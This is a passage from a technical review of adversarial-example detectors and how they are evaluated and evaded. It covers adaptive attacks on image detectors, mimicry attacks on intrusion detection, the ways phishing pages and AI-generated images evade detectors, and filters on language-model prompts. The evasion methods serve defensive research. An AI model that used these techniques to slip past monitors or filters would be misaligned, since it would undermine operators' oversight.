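A badly chosen perturbation budget can make a result meaningless. Tramèr gives the example of Raghuram and colleagues, who reported that their detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on MNIST digits at a false positive rate of up to 20%. They allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could often turn a 3 into a genuine-looking 8, and a detector can't reject such images without also rejecting ordinary 8s. The low miss rate therefore shows that the attack used in the test was much weaker than the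 best available.

Testing with a weak attack can make a detector look better than it is, even when the attacker is unaware of the detector. Xin Li and Fuxin Li built a detector that runs a series of checks on the classifier's hidden layers and rejects an image if any check fails. In their own tests, the first check caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. When Carlini and Wagner tested the detector on MNIST with their stronger attack, the first check caught 62% of attacks with 37% false positives, and the full series rejected 92% of clean digits.

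An adaptive attack can be very simple. Li and Li also proposed blurring each image before classifying it, which undid 80% of Carlini and Wagner's weakest successful attacks on digits. But blurring is a fixed calculation, so an attacker can treat it as the network's first layer and compute gradients through it. When Carlini and Wagner did this, their attack needed no larger changes to the images than it had without the blur.

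A defence can also look effective because the undefended model it is compared with is weak. Bhagoji and colleagues gave their classifier only the main directions of variation in each digit. Fooling the network took changes nearly three times as large when it used 25 of these directions as when it used all 784. But the network had a simple design, and almost any standard image network without a defence was harder to fool than this one was with it.

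Carlini and Wagner ask for error rates because accuracy alone is ambiguous. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms has an accuracy of 60%. A detector that catches every attack but flags 80% of clean images also has an accuracy of 60%.

Other researchers need a detector's code to attack the version its designers built. Carlini and Wagner couldn't obtain code for seven of the ten detectors they tested and had to rebuild them. When a rebuilt detector performs badly, a reader can't be sure whether the design is weak or the copy is inaccurate.

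### Checking the attack

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the attacker's gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. A gradient attack then fails, but an attack with another objective or search method may succeed. The dropout detector masked gradients for an attacker who computed them through the probabilities, but not for one who used the logits.

Some checks can expose a failing attack without anyone having to find a better one:

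- The attack should nearly always fool the classifier when there is no detector. If it can't do that, its failure against both is uninformative.
- Taking more steps shouldn't help the defender. The 100-step attack on GraphRectify failed this check.
- A larger budget shouldn't help the defender either, since it permits every change that a smaller one does. With no limit at all, the attacker can submit a genuine photograph of another class, so an attack that still fails must be faulty.
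- An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't. If random search works better, the gradients are probably misleading.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that an attack is the best possible. Several search methods can agree because they share a poor objective.

### From error rates to robust accuracy

Three errors can cost a system robust accuracy with detection on an image: a wrong label for the clean version, a false alarm or a missed attack. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

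$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{clean error}$$

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of attacks that the detector misses. Tramèr applies this bound to Raghuram and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. They reported up to 20% false positives, 19% missed attacks and a 5% clean error, which add up to 44% and leave a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The true figure could be higher because one image can fail in more than one way.

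The bound is valid only if all three rates refer to the same threshold and the missed attacks come from the best possible attack. Tramèr proved that a robust detector implies an equally robust, though very slow, classifier at half the budget. Raghuram and colleagues used an L2 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, and the best classifier Tramèr knew of was right on only 10% of images at a budget of 2. He concluded that a stronger attack would probably break their detector.

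AUROC alone doesn't give the error rates that the bound needs. Three invented detectors, each with an AUROC of 90% and a clean error of 5%, show how much it leaves open:

| How the suspicion scores overlap | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | Robust accuracy at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of attacks score below every clean image, the rest above | 90% | At least 84% |
| Clean and attacked scores follow two overlapping bell curves | 30% | At least 24% |
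| 10% of clean images score above every attack, the rest below | 0% | No guarantee |

An AUROC of 90% implies that at some threshold the false positive and false negative rates add up to no more than about 45%. But it doesn't identify that threshold or show how many of the errors would be false alarms. When Tramèr applied the bound to published detectors, he left out those with only an AUROC figure, and he encouraged researchers to directly report robust accuracy with detection.

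### How the standards developed

Carlini and Wagner noted in a 2017 paper that many of their recommendations might seem obvious, yet most of the papers they had examined followed none of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined misleading gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, provided guidelines. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues focused on attacks designed for a particular defence. Tramèr later cited the 2017 and 2020 papers for completely breaking many published detectors.

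Detectors received less scrutiny than robust classifiers. Tramèr wrote that they lacked the strong guidelines and benchmarks available for classifiers, and had no long-standing baseline comparable to adversarial training. The vast majority of the 14 detection papers he examined included no adaptive attacks. The designers showed that their detector caught some fixed attacks and concluded that it would catch all attacks within the same budget, which treats the problem as anomaly detection.

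### USAD, a test for batches of queries

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, returned to the idea of testing a whole batch of inputs, which Grosse and colleagues had tried in 2017. They argue that the earlier statistic mainly detects a shift in the average, while attacks also change how the data vary. Their detector compares a batch of queries $Y$ with clean reference images $X$, using the values in the classifier's last hidden layer. One part of the score is

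$$\big(V(X)-V(Y)\big)^2, \qquad V(Y) = 1 - \text{average similarity of two images in } Y$$

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. The other part measures how an image's hidden values vary together when someone adds slight random noise to the image. Shuffling the two sets gives a threshold at which the detector flags at most 5% of clean batches.

USAD flagged nearly every batch of 10 CIFAR-10 images altered by attacks that ignored the detector and changed each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels. An improved version of the older statistic flagged 29% of batches. Zhou and colleagues also tested five attack methods on ImageNet, as well as L2 attacks and attacks on video.

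They then ran two adaptive attacks against USAD on CIFAR-10. The first, which followed the gradient of the classifier's loss minus the detection score, lowered the detection rate from 100% to 81.8% for batches of 10 images but left it at 100% for batches of 50. The second, an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, lowered the rate for batches of 50 to 44.8%. So 44.8% is a fair summary of USAD's measured robustness at that batch size, although the paper's main text describes only the weaker attack's results.

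The better detection result probably comes from a poor search for adversarial examples. Zhou and colleagues limited their standard iterative attacks to five steps, each a fifth of the maximum change allowed per pixel, and apparently used the same settings for the adaptive attack. Starting from the original image, a pixel can reach that maximum only if all five steps move it in the same direction, which leaves no steps to correct a wrong move. The more successful attack took 200 steps, but it used fixed weights for its different aims, so a search over those weights might lower detection further.

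USAD's results also fail the budget check. For one unaware attack on batches of 50 images, detection was 21.9% with a budget of one brightness level, 98.5% with two and 100% with three. But an attacker who may change pixels by three levels can also change them by just one, and the 100% figure describes an attack that uses its whole budget. How much the attacker gains from making smaller changes depends on how many images a one-level change can turn into successful attacks.

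An even simpler evasion is to send ordinary photographs along with the attacks. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect with attacks of up to 8 brightness levels that ignored the detector, using 100 reference images:

| Share of attacks in the batch | Batches of 100 flagged | Batches of 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 27.3% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 8.9% | 6.7% |

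When 1% of the queries are attacks, the detector does little better than its 5% false alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues' analysis explains why larger batches help so little. If $n$ is the number of reference images, $m$ the batch size, $\eta$ the share of attacks and $\Delta$ the difference between clean and attacked images in the relevant statistic, reliable detection requires

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\eta^2\Delta^2$$

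to exceed a constant that depends on the error rates the operator will accept. Halving the share of attacks therefore requires four times as much effective data. With 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 100 to 1,000 raises the first factor only from 50 to 91.

Because the method tests for any difference between two distributions, it can also flag harmless changes. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, the two parts of the score, tested separately, flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of clean batches. After resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of these batches, Zhou and colleagues still detected over 99% of batches from an attacker unaware of the detector. The results for adaptive attacks use the 5% setting, so the most important detection rate, against an informed attacker at 1% false alarms, remains unknown.

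### A second network that checks the answer

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (*Learning to Verify*, 2026) kept the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, to check its predictions. The suspicion score is one minus the probability the verifier gives the classifier's predicted label. If the classifier predicts "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97.

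The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier $f$. During training, a seven-step attack searches for an image $u$ that minimises

$$\ell(f(u), r) - \ell(g(u), y) + 0.05\,G(u, r)$$

where $g$ is the verifier, $y$ the true label, $r$ a wrong label and $\ell$ the loss for a given label. The last term penalises images whose hidden values look unlike those of genuine members of class $r$. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call the typical values of each class its signature. They then train the verifier to give the true label on these images, which amounts to adversarial training.

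Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests follow most of the protocol. The attacker knew both networks, and the gradient attacks took 80 steps. The researchers checked that every altered image stayed within its budget, and found that 96.4% to nearly 100% of attacks made the classifier give the chosen wrong label. They trained each system three times, reported detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, and released their code.

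The table shows results for a gradient attack with an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels and for a Carlini–Wagner attack with an L2 budget of 3.0. The columns for accepted attacks use a threshold that flags about 5% of clean images.

| Images | Caught at 1% FPR, L-infinity | Attacks accepted, L-infinity | Caught at 1% FPR, L2 | Attacks accepted, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 57.2% | 1.4% | 95.6% |
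| SVHN | 24.8% | 56.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 29.0% | 51.3% | 47.2% | 37.6% |

The verifier misses more than half of the L-infinity attacks, but four simpler detectors missed 97% to 100% when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each one directly. They also ran two other L-infinity attacks that were not used to train the verifier, and the results were nearly identical. This is weak evidence that the search for attacks was thorough, but an attack with a better objective could still defeat the verifier, as one did with dropout. The training attacks' objective is flawed because it pushes the verifier away from the true label, whereas an attacker needs the verifier to favour the same wrong label as the classifier.

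Image size may explain part of the difference between the L2 results. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8 brightness levels produces an L2 distance of 1.74. The L2 attack had a budget of 3.0, so it could make larger changes than any the verifier had trained on. STL-10 photographs have nine times as many values at their original size, so the same change to each value produces an L2 distance of 5.2, well above the budget.

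Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When they left out training on attacks, the share of attacks accepted on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8% in the run they used for this comparison. Removing the signatures improved detection, and the average share of accepted attacks fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. The signatures, which give the paper its subtitle, therefore don't account for the method's resistance to attack, but they did help the verifier label clean images correctly.

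Tramèr's bound converts the CIFAR-10 result into robust accuracy. The classifier's clean error is 7.0%, and the verifier flags 5.6% of clean images and misses 57.2% of attacks. These add up to 69.8%, so robust accuracy against this attack is at least 30%. It can't exceed about 43%, because more than half of the attacks get through. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could do better by choosing the easiest one for each image. Tramèr's paper cites a robust classifier that, with no option to reject, classified 59% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a larger perturbation budget of 10 brightness levels. By this measure the verifier is worse than a robust classifier alone, although it lets an operator keep an existing classifier with 93% accuracy on clean images.

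### Tests by other researchers

Designers have little incentive to find the attack that breaks their own detector, so tests by others carry more weight. Zhou and colleagues, who designed a detector called USAD, re-tested PFD, a 2025 detector that judges images one at a time. PFD detected none of the images altered by an adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack. This is strong evidence against PFD. It is weaker evidence that USAD is better, because USAD's designers wrote the attacks on both detectors and had more reason to perfect the one against PFD.

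The published figures for USAD and the verifier don't show which is better. USAD's 44.8% is a share of batches made up entirely of attacks, while the verifier's 42.8% detection rate on CIFAR-10 is a share of single images, and the two tests used different attacks and different limits on changes to the images. A shared benchmark would need to fix the classifier, the limit on changes and the false positive rate, and keep accepting new attacks after a detector is published. It would also need to score batch detectors on batches that mix attacks with ordinary images, since an attacker can choose how many ordinary photographs to send with each crafted one.

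## Detectors and attackers outside the laboratory

Most of the attackers in the experiments described so far had to keep their changes small, and many had the model's gradients. A person breaking into a computer usually has no gradients but can change anything that doesn't stop the break-in from working. Engineers who build intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer or network for signs of a break-in, faced such attackers long before anyone altered photographs to fool neural networks.

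### Imitating normal behaviour

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies detectors that monitor a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. In the best-known design, the detector records every sequence of six consecutive calls that a program makes while nobody is attacking it. It then counts how many of the program's later sequences are not in the record. If an intruder takes over a mail program, changes the password file and starts listening for network connections, several unfamiliar sequences appear. This is anomaly detection, and it works well against intruders who ignore the detector.

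An intruder can evade a detector that records runs of calls by adding calls that make the sequence familiar. Suppose a simplified detector records pairs of calls instead of runs of six, and the program it monitors normally makes the calls open, read, close, open, write, close. An intruder who has taken control of the program wants to read one file and then write to another. The pair "read, write" is not in the record, so making those two calls in a row raises an alarm. But every pair in the sequence read, close, open, write is in the record, and the two extra calls can act on files that don't matter.

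Wagner and Soto call this a mimicry attack. They argue that nearly every system call can serve as padding, and converted a ready-made attack into one that pH, a working detector of this type, did not detect. They tested only pH, mainly because it was the only system whose full source code they could get. Part of the weakness was that almost all such detectors ignored the details of each call, so opening a harmless library file looked the same as opening the password file for writing.

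The attacker in this study needs no gradients and has no perturbation budget, so the padded sequence can be many times longer than the original, as long as it does the same damage. The attacker must know how the detector works and roughly what its record contains. Wagner and Soto thought both assumptions reasonable, because source code leaks and the same software behaves similarly on similar machines. An attacker can examine the records on several other machines and use only the behaviour common to all of them.

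Unusual behaviour can also be harmless, as when a new backup program reads thousands of files in an order the detector has never recorded. In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson drew attention to this gap between unusual and malicious activity in network intrusion detection. Mimicry attacks exploit the same gap with malicious behaviour that is not unusual.

### Detecting altered network traffic

Many newer intrusion detection systems use a classifier trained on both harmless and malicious traffic. An attacker can try to fool it by changing the traffic slightly, for example by lengthening the pauses between packets. In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues placed a second detector in front of the classifier to catch such changes. An undisguised attack counts as clean for MANDA, which should let it through for the classifier to catch.

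MANDA combines two signals. It looks for inputs that the classifier labels harmless but that lie close to known attacks, because disguised malicious traffic has to do the same damage as other malicious traffic and so should still resemble it. It also adds a little noise to the input and checks whether the label changes, because adversarial examples tend to lie near the classifier's decision boundary.

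On NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network connections, MANDA caught 98.41% of adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack at a false positive rate of 5%. On CICIDS, another collection, it caught up to 98.50% at the same false positive rate. At the NSL-KDD rates, if attackers altered 100 connections in a million, only about 0.2% of alarms would come from altered connections.

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the classifier's parameters but only black-box access to MANDA, by which they mean the attacker can send it queries but can't see inside it. Carlini and Wagner's attack doesn't usually take a detector into account, so the 98.41% doesn't measure what this attacker could achieve. An attacker who could see MANDA's decisions might try variants until one passed. If each variant had an independent 1.59% chance, 100 of them would give an 80% chance of success, and the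 attacker could also learn from each rejection.

Both signals also depend on the attacker's choices. An attacker can move further past the decision boundary, but this requires a larger change. Malicious traffic doesn't have to resemble other malicious traffic. Wang and colleagues cite work in which researchers evaded detection by making the messages that control infected computers look like Facebook chat.

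Researchers dispute how much of this an outsider could do in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that real attackers can't see a deployed system's gradients and that operators don't design these systems for outsiders to query. The measured features also constrain each other. If an attacker doubles every pause between packets, the connection lasts longer and the packet rate falls, so an attack that chooses each number separately may produce values that no real traffic could have. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews overlooked how modern models change over time, which can make an attacker's knowledge out of date.

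These objections apply most strongly to gradient attacks. They apply less to mimicry, because an attacker can buy the same product and test disguises on it without querying the victim's system.

### Looking for gradients in the field

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by researchers from universities and industry, is the best-known attempt to find out what real attackers did. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that looks for websites imitating real ones to steal passwords.

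In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small part of the remainder more closely and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The attackers had used simple tricks known for decades, such as stretching a logo or changing the style of a company's name, and none of the pages showed evidence of gradient-based methods.

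The sample can't show how rare gradient attacks are, because it contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A successful attack can make a detector confidently wrong, and such a page would not have gone to the experts. An attacker also has no reason to leave evidence of the method. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some real attackers may compute gradients, and they call for forensic research that could detect this. Their evidence does show that attackers didn't need gradients to make a commercial detector uncertain.

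Two further cases in the paper show why the usual measures of attack cost can mislead:

- **A phishing contest.** In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Counting only queries leaves out the time people spend thinking.
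- **Facebook's spam detector.** The system has four layers, which mix machine learning with other methods. The upper layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The response is not immediate and combines several layers, so spammers may not learn which of them blocked a message. A query attack of the kind described earlier would get little useful feedback.

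Researchers seldom study such systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a monetary cost, and none measured human effort.

Practitioners often see little reason to defend against these attacks. The idea for the paper came from a 2022 seminar that opened with a survey of practitioners by Kathrin Grosse, whose team had built one of the early detectors. When asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems, practitioners replied, "Why do so?" Several people from industry at the seminar said that real attackers guess. The survey answers are evidence of practitioners' priorities rather than of how often attacks occur, since people who don't look for adversarial examples are unlikely to find any.

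### What phishing detectors miss

Three years later, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) published a larger field study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They collected 451,514 phishing pages between July 2021 and July 2023, imitating 270 brands. They then tested seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of genuine sites, retraining them on the same brands where necessary. Most detectors did worse than their designers had reported. One caught 88% of pages imitating brands it knew but also flagged 16% of genuine pages. Another flagged no genuine pages but caught only 66%.

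Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, between 35% and 76% of the misses involved visible changes, such as added text, a different background or no logo. Outdated logos accounted for 15% of one detector's misses and 19% of another's. An old logo need not be a deliberate disguise, since the criminal may have copied an old page.

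The other missed pages had logos that looked like the real ones. Many scored a little below the detector's threshold, and Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be making subtle changes to stay below it. The evidence for this is thin. Every missed logo must score below the threshold, and they count any score from 0.6 up to the threshold of 0.83 as close. A poor-quality copy of a logo could also score in that range.

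In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues altered logos on pages from 110 brands and gave the pages misspelt addresses like those that phishers use. They compared visible edits with small perturbations from five attack methods, including the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The table gives the share of pages that two of the detectors caught:

| Change to the logo | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
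|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 67.7% |
| Small perturbations, all methods | 21.0% | 58.7% |
| Visible edits, all types | 18.6% | 53.0% |
| Blurred | 9.2% | 32.2% |
| Removed | 0.8% | 11.4% |

Removing the logo worked far better than perturbing it. An attack designed for the whole detection system might do better than these standard perturbations, so the comparison doesn't show that perturbations are weak in general. But it explains why a phisher might not bother with them. The page has to deceive a person, which it can do without staying within some distance of an original, and many visible edits leave it convincing enough. Ji and colleagues cite the user study in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, as evidence that altered pages can threaten people as well as detectors.

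The small-change model therefore fits phishing poorly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes more broadly that it is unclear how the standard model applies to deployed systems and that attackers have other methods.

### Why the attacker's habits can change

Attackers' current methods partly reflect what each method costs. Suppose a phishing page without a logo costs £1 to make and gets past the detector half the time, while a page altered with gradients costs £100 and always gets past. The first method costs £2 per success, so nobody uses the second. If the operator installs a detector that catches 99.5% of pages without logos, the first method costs £200 per success and the gradient method becomes cheaper. A survey of attacks from before the change would not have revealed this risk.

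Apruzzese and colleagues also reason from costs. They conclude that it is worth having defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. That is sound advice for an operator who keeps watching for changes.

Attackers can create adversarial examples without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best one and repeats. This search differs from a gradient attack only in how the attacker picks the candidates. If the attack succeeds, the file is still a crafted input, but a detector that looks for marks left by gradient methods might miss it.

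### Detectors of AI-generated images

Software that distinguishes AI-generated images from photographs faces attackers because people who spread fake pictures want it to fail. These products are usually called detectors, but they are two-label classifiers, so changing a fake picture until the software labels it real is an ordinary evasion attack. Keeping the changes small matters more here than in phishing, because the attacker usually wants to preserve the picture's quality.

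Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built a test set for such software. They took 4,800 photographs and 19,200 images from four image generators, and altered each one to fool seven detectors at once by maximising

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y,\,\theta_m)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $y$ the correct label, $\theta_m$ the parameters of detector $m$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Averaging over $M=7$ detectors favours changes that exploit shared weaknesses, and these changes are more likely to work against a detector the attacker has never seen. Three attack methods and three limits on the size of the change (8, 16 and 32 brightness levels out of 255) produced 216,000 altered images.

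The altered images degraded every detector outside the seven that Eddoubi and colleagues tested. One commercial detector rated a fake picture as fake with 70% confidence, but rated it as real with 91% confidence after they added a perturbation computed on a different detector. The picture had circulated in 2023 and affected the stock market before it was exposed as fake. Eddoubi and colleagues also report that detectors are vulnerable to white-box attacks, and cite earlier work in which perturbations transferred best between detectors of similar design. An attacker who can guess the type of model behind a commercial service therefore has an advantage.

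Some detectors failed even without an attack. One had an AUROC of 46% on the unaltered test images, slightly worse than guessing, and 99% after Eddoubi and colleagues retrained it on similar images. They suspect it failed at first because the test images' compression and other processing differed too much from its original training data. They retrained the weak detectors before attacking them, because they could learn little from attacking a detector that already failed.

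Eddoubi and colleagues stress that RAID, like any fixed set of attacks, can show that a detector is weak but not that it is strong. A detector trained on RAID's images could also end up recognising its perturbations and little else. Failure on RAID needs careful interpretation too. Eddoubi and colleagues saved the images without lossy compression, whereas social networks often compress pictures, which can weaken a transferred perturbation. Because 80% of RAID's images are AI-generated, software that always answered "AI-generated" would be right for 80% of them.

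### Filters on prompts

A language model takes a text prompt and writes a reply. An input filter checks the prompt first and determines whether to pass it on. The filter is a detector in the sense used throughout this report, but the distance between prompts is little help in defining what it should detect, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request's meaning, and someone can reword a request completely without changing its meaning.

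Prompts also need a substitute for the unchanged true class, which for a photograph of a cat is "cat". The closest equivalent is what the sender is asking for and whether the operator's rules allow the model to provide it. A crafted prompt is then one that somebody has worded to get a reply the rules forbid, based on how they expect the model or filter to respond. As with malware and phishing, the altered version must still get the attacker what they want.

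Under this definition, a plainly worded request for something forbidden is not crafted, but the filter should still stop it. Careful wording also doesn't show that a prompt is harmful, because ordinary users rephrase questions when the first reply is poor. The filter therefore has to classify prompts by what they request and can't rely on signs of crafting. As with other detectors, a filter that stops nearly every example in a fixed test set may still fail against people who adapt their prompts to it.

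The main drawback of a filter is its false refusals, the legitimate prompts it blocks, and an average rate can hide which users they affect. Suppose a filter refuses 0.1% of everyday prompts but 30% of legitimate prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. If sensitive prompts are 1% of legitimate traffic, the overall false refusal rate is only 0.4%, but three-quarters of the false refusals affect people like the nurse. A published false refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer describes the prompts it was measured on.

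In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptography and AI, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) argue that defences based on the meaning of inputs and outputs will be inadequate as AI agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure. They favour protecting the whole system, including the path data take to the model.

### Checking where an input came from

A system can verify an input's source instead of judging its appearance. For example, a camera could attach a digital signature to each picture, a code that only someone with the camera's secret key can produce. If anyone later changes a single pixel, the signature no longer matches, so even a perturbation too small to see fails the check.

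To get an altered picture past this check, an attacker has to steal the key, take over the camera or find a fault in the software. The check isn't a learned model, so it has no decision boundary that the attacker can approach by following a gradient. It therefore fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than the detectors described earlier do.

Allen and colleagues describe similar protection for programs that fetch data from the web. A component they call an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is true. Nor can it rule out crafted inputs. If a website lets visitors post comments, an authenticated copy of a page may include text that a visitor wrote to mislead a language model.

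A signed photograph can still mislead a classifier. Allen and colleagues use a self-driving car that must stop at stop signs as their example of an automated decision. Authentication could stop an attacker from altering the video between the camera and the program. It couldn't help if somebody had altered the stop sign itself, because the camera would record what was in front of it and sign the video. An image of someone wearing the glasses that fool face recognition would pass authentication for the same reason.

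Authentication also works only where legitimate senders can use it. Suppose an insurer asks customers for photographs of damaged cars, and 40% of honest customers have phones that sign their pictures. Rejecting every unsigned picture would block digitally altered copies from anyone without a valid key, but the false positive rate would be 60%. The insurer could instead accept signed pictures more readily and send the rest to a detector or a person. The detector would then receive pictures from honest customers whose phones can't sign them and from every attacker who prefers not to sign.
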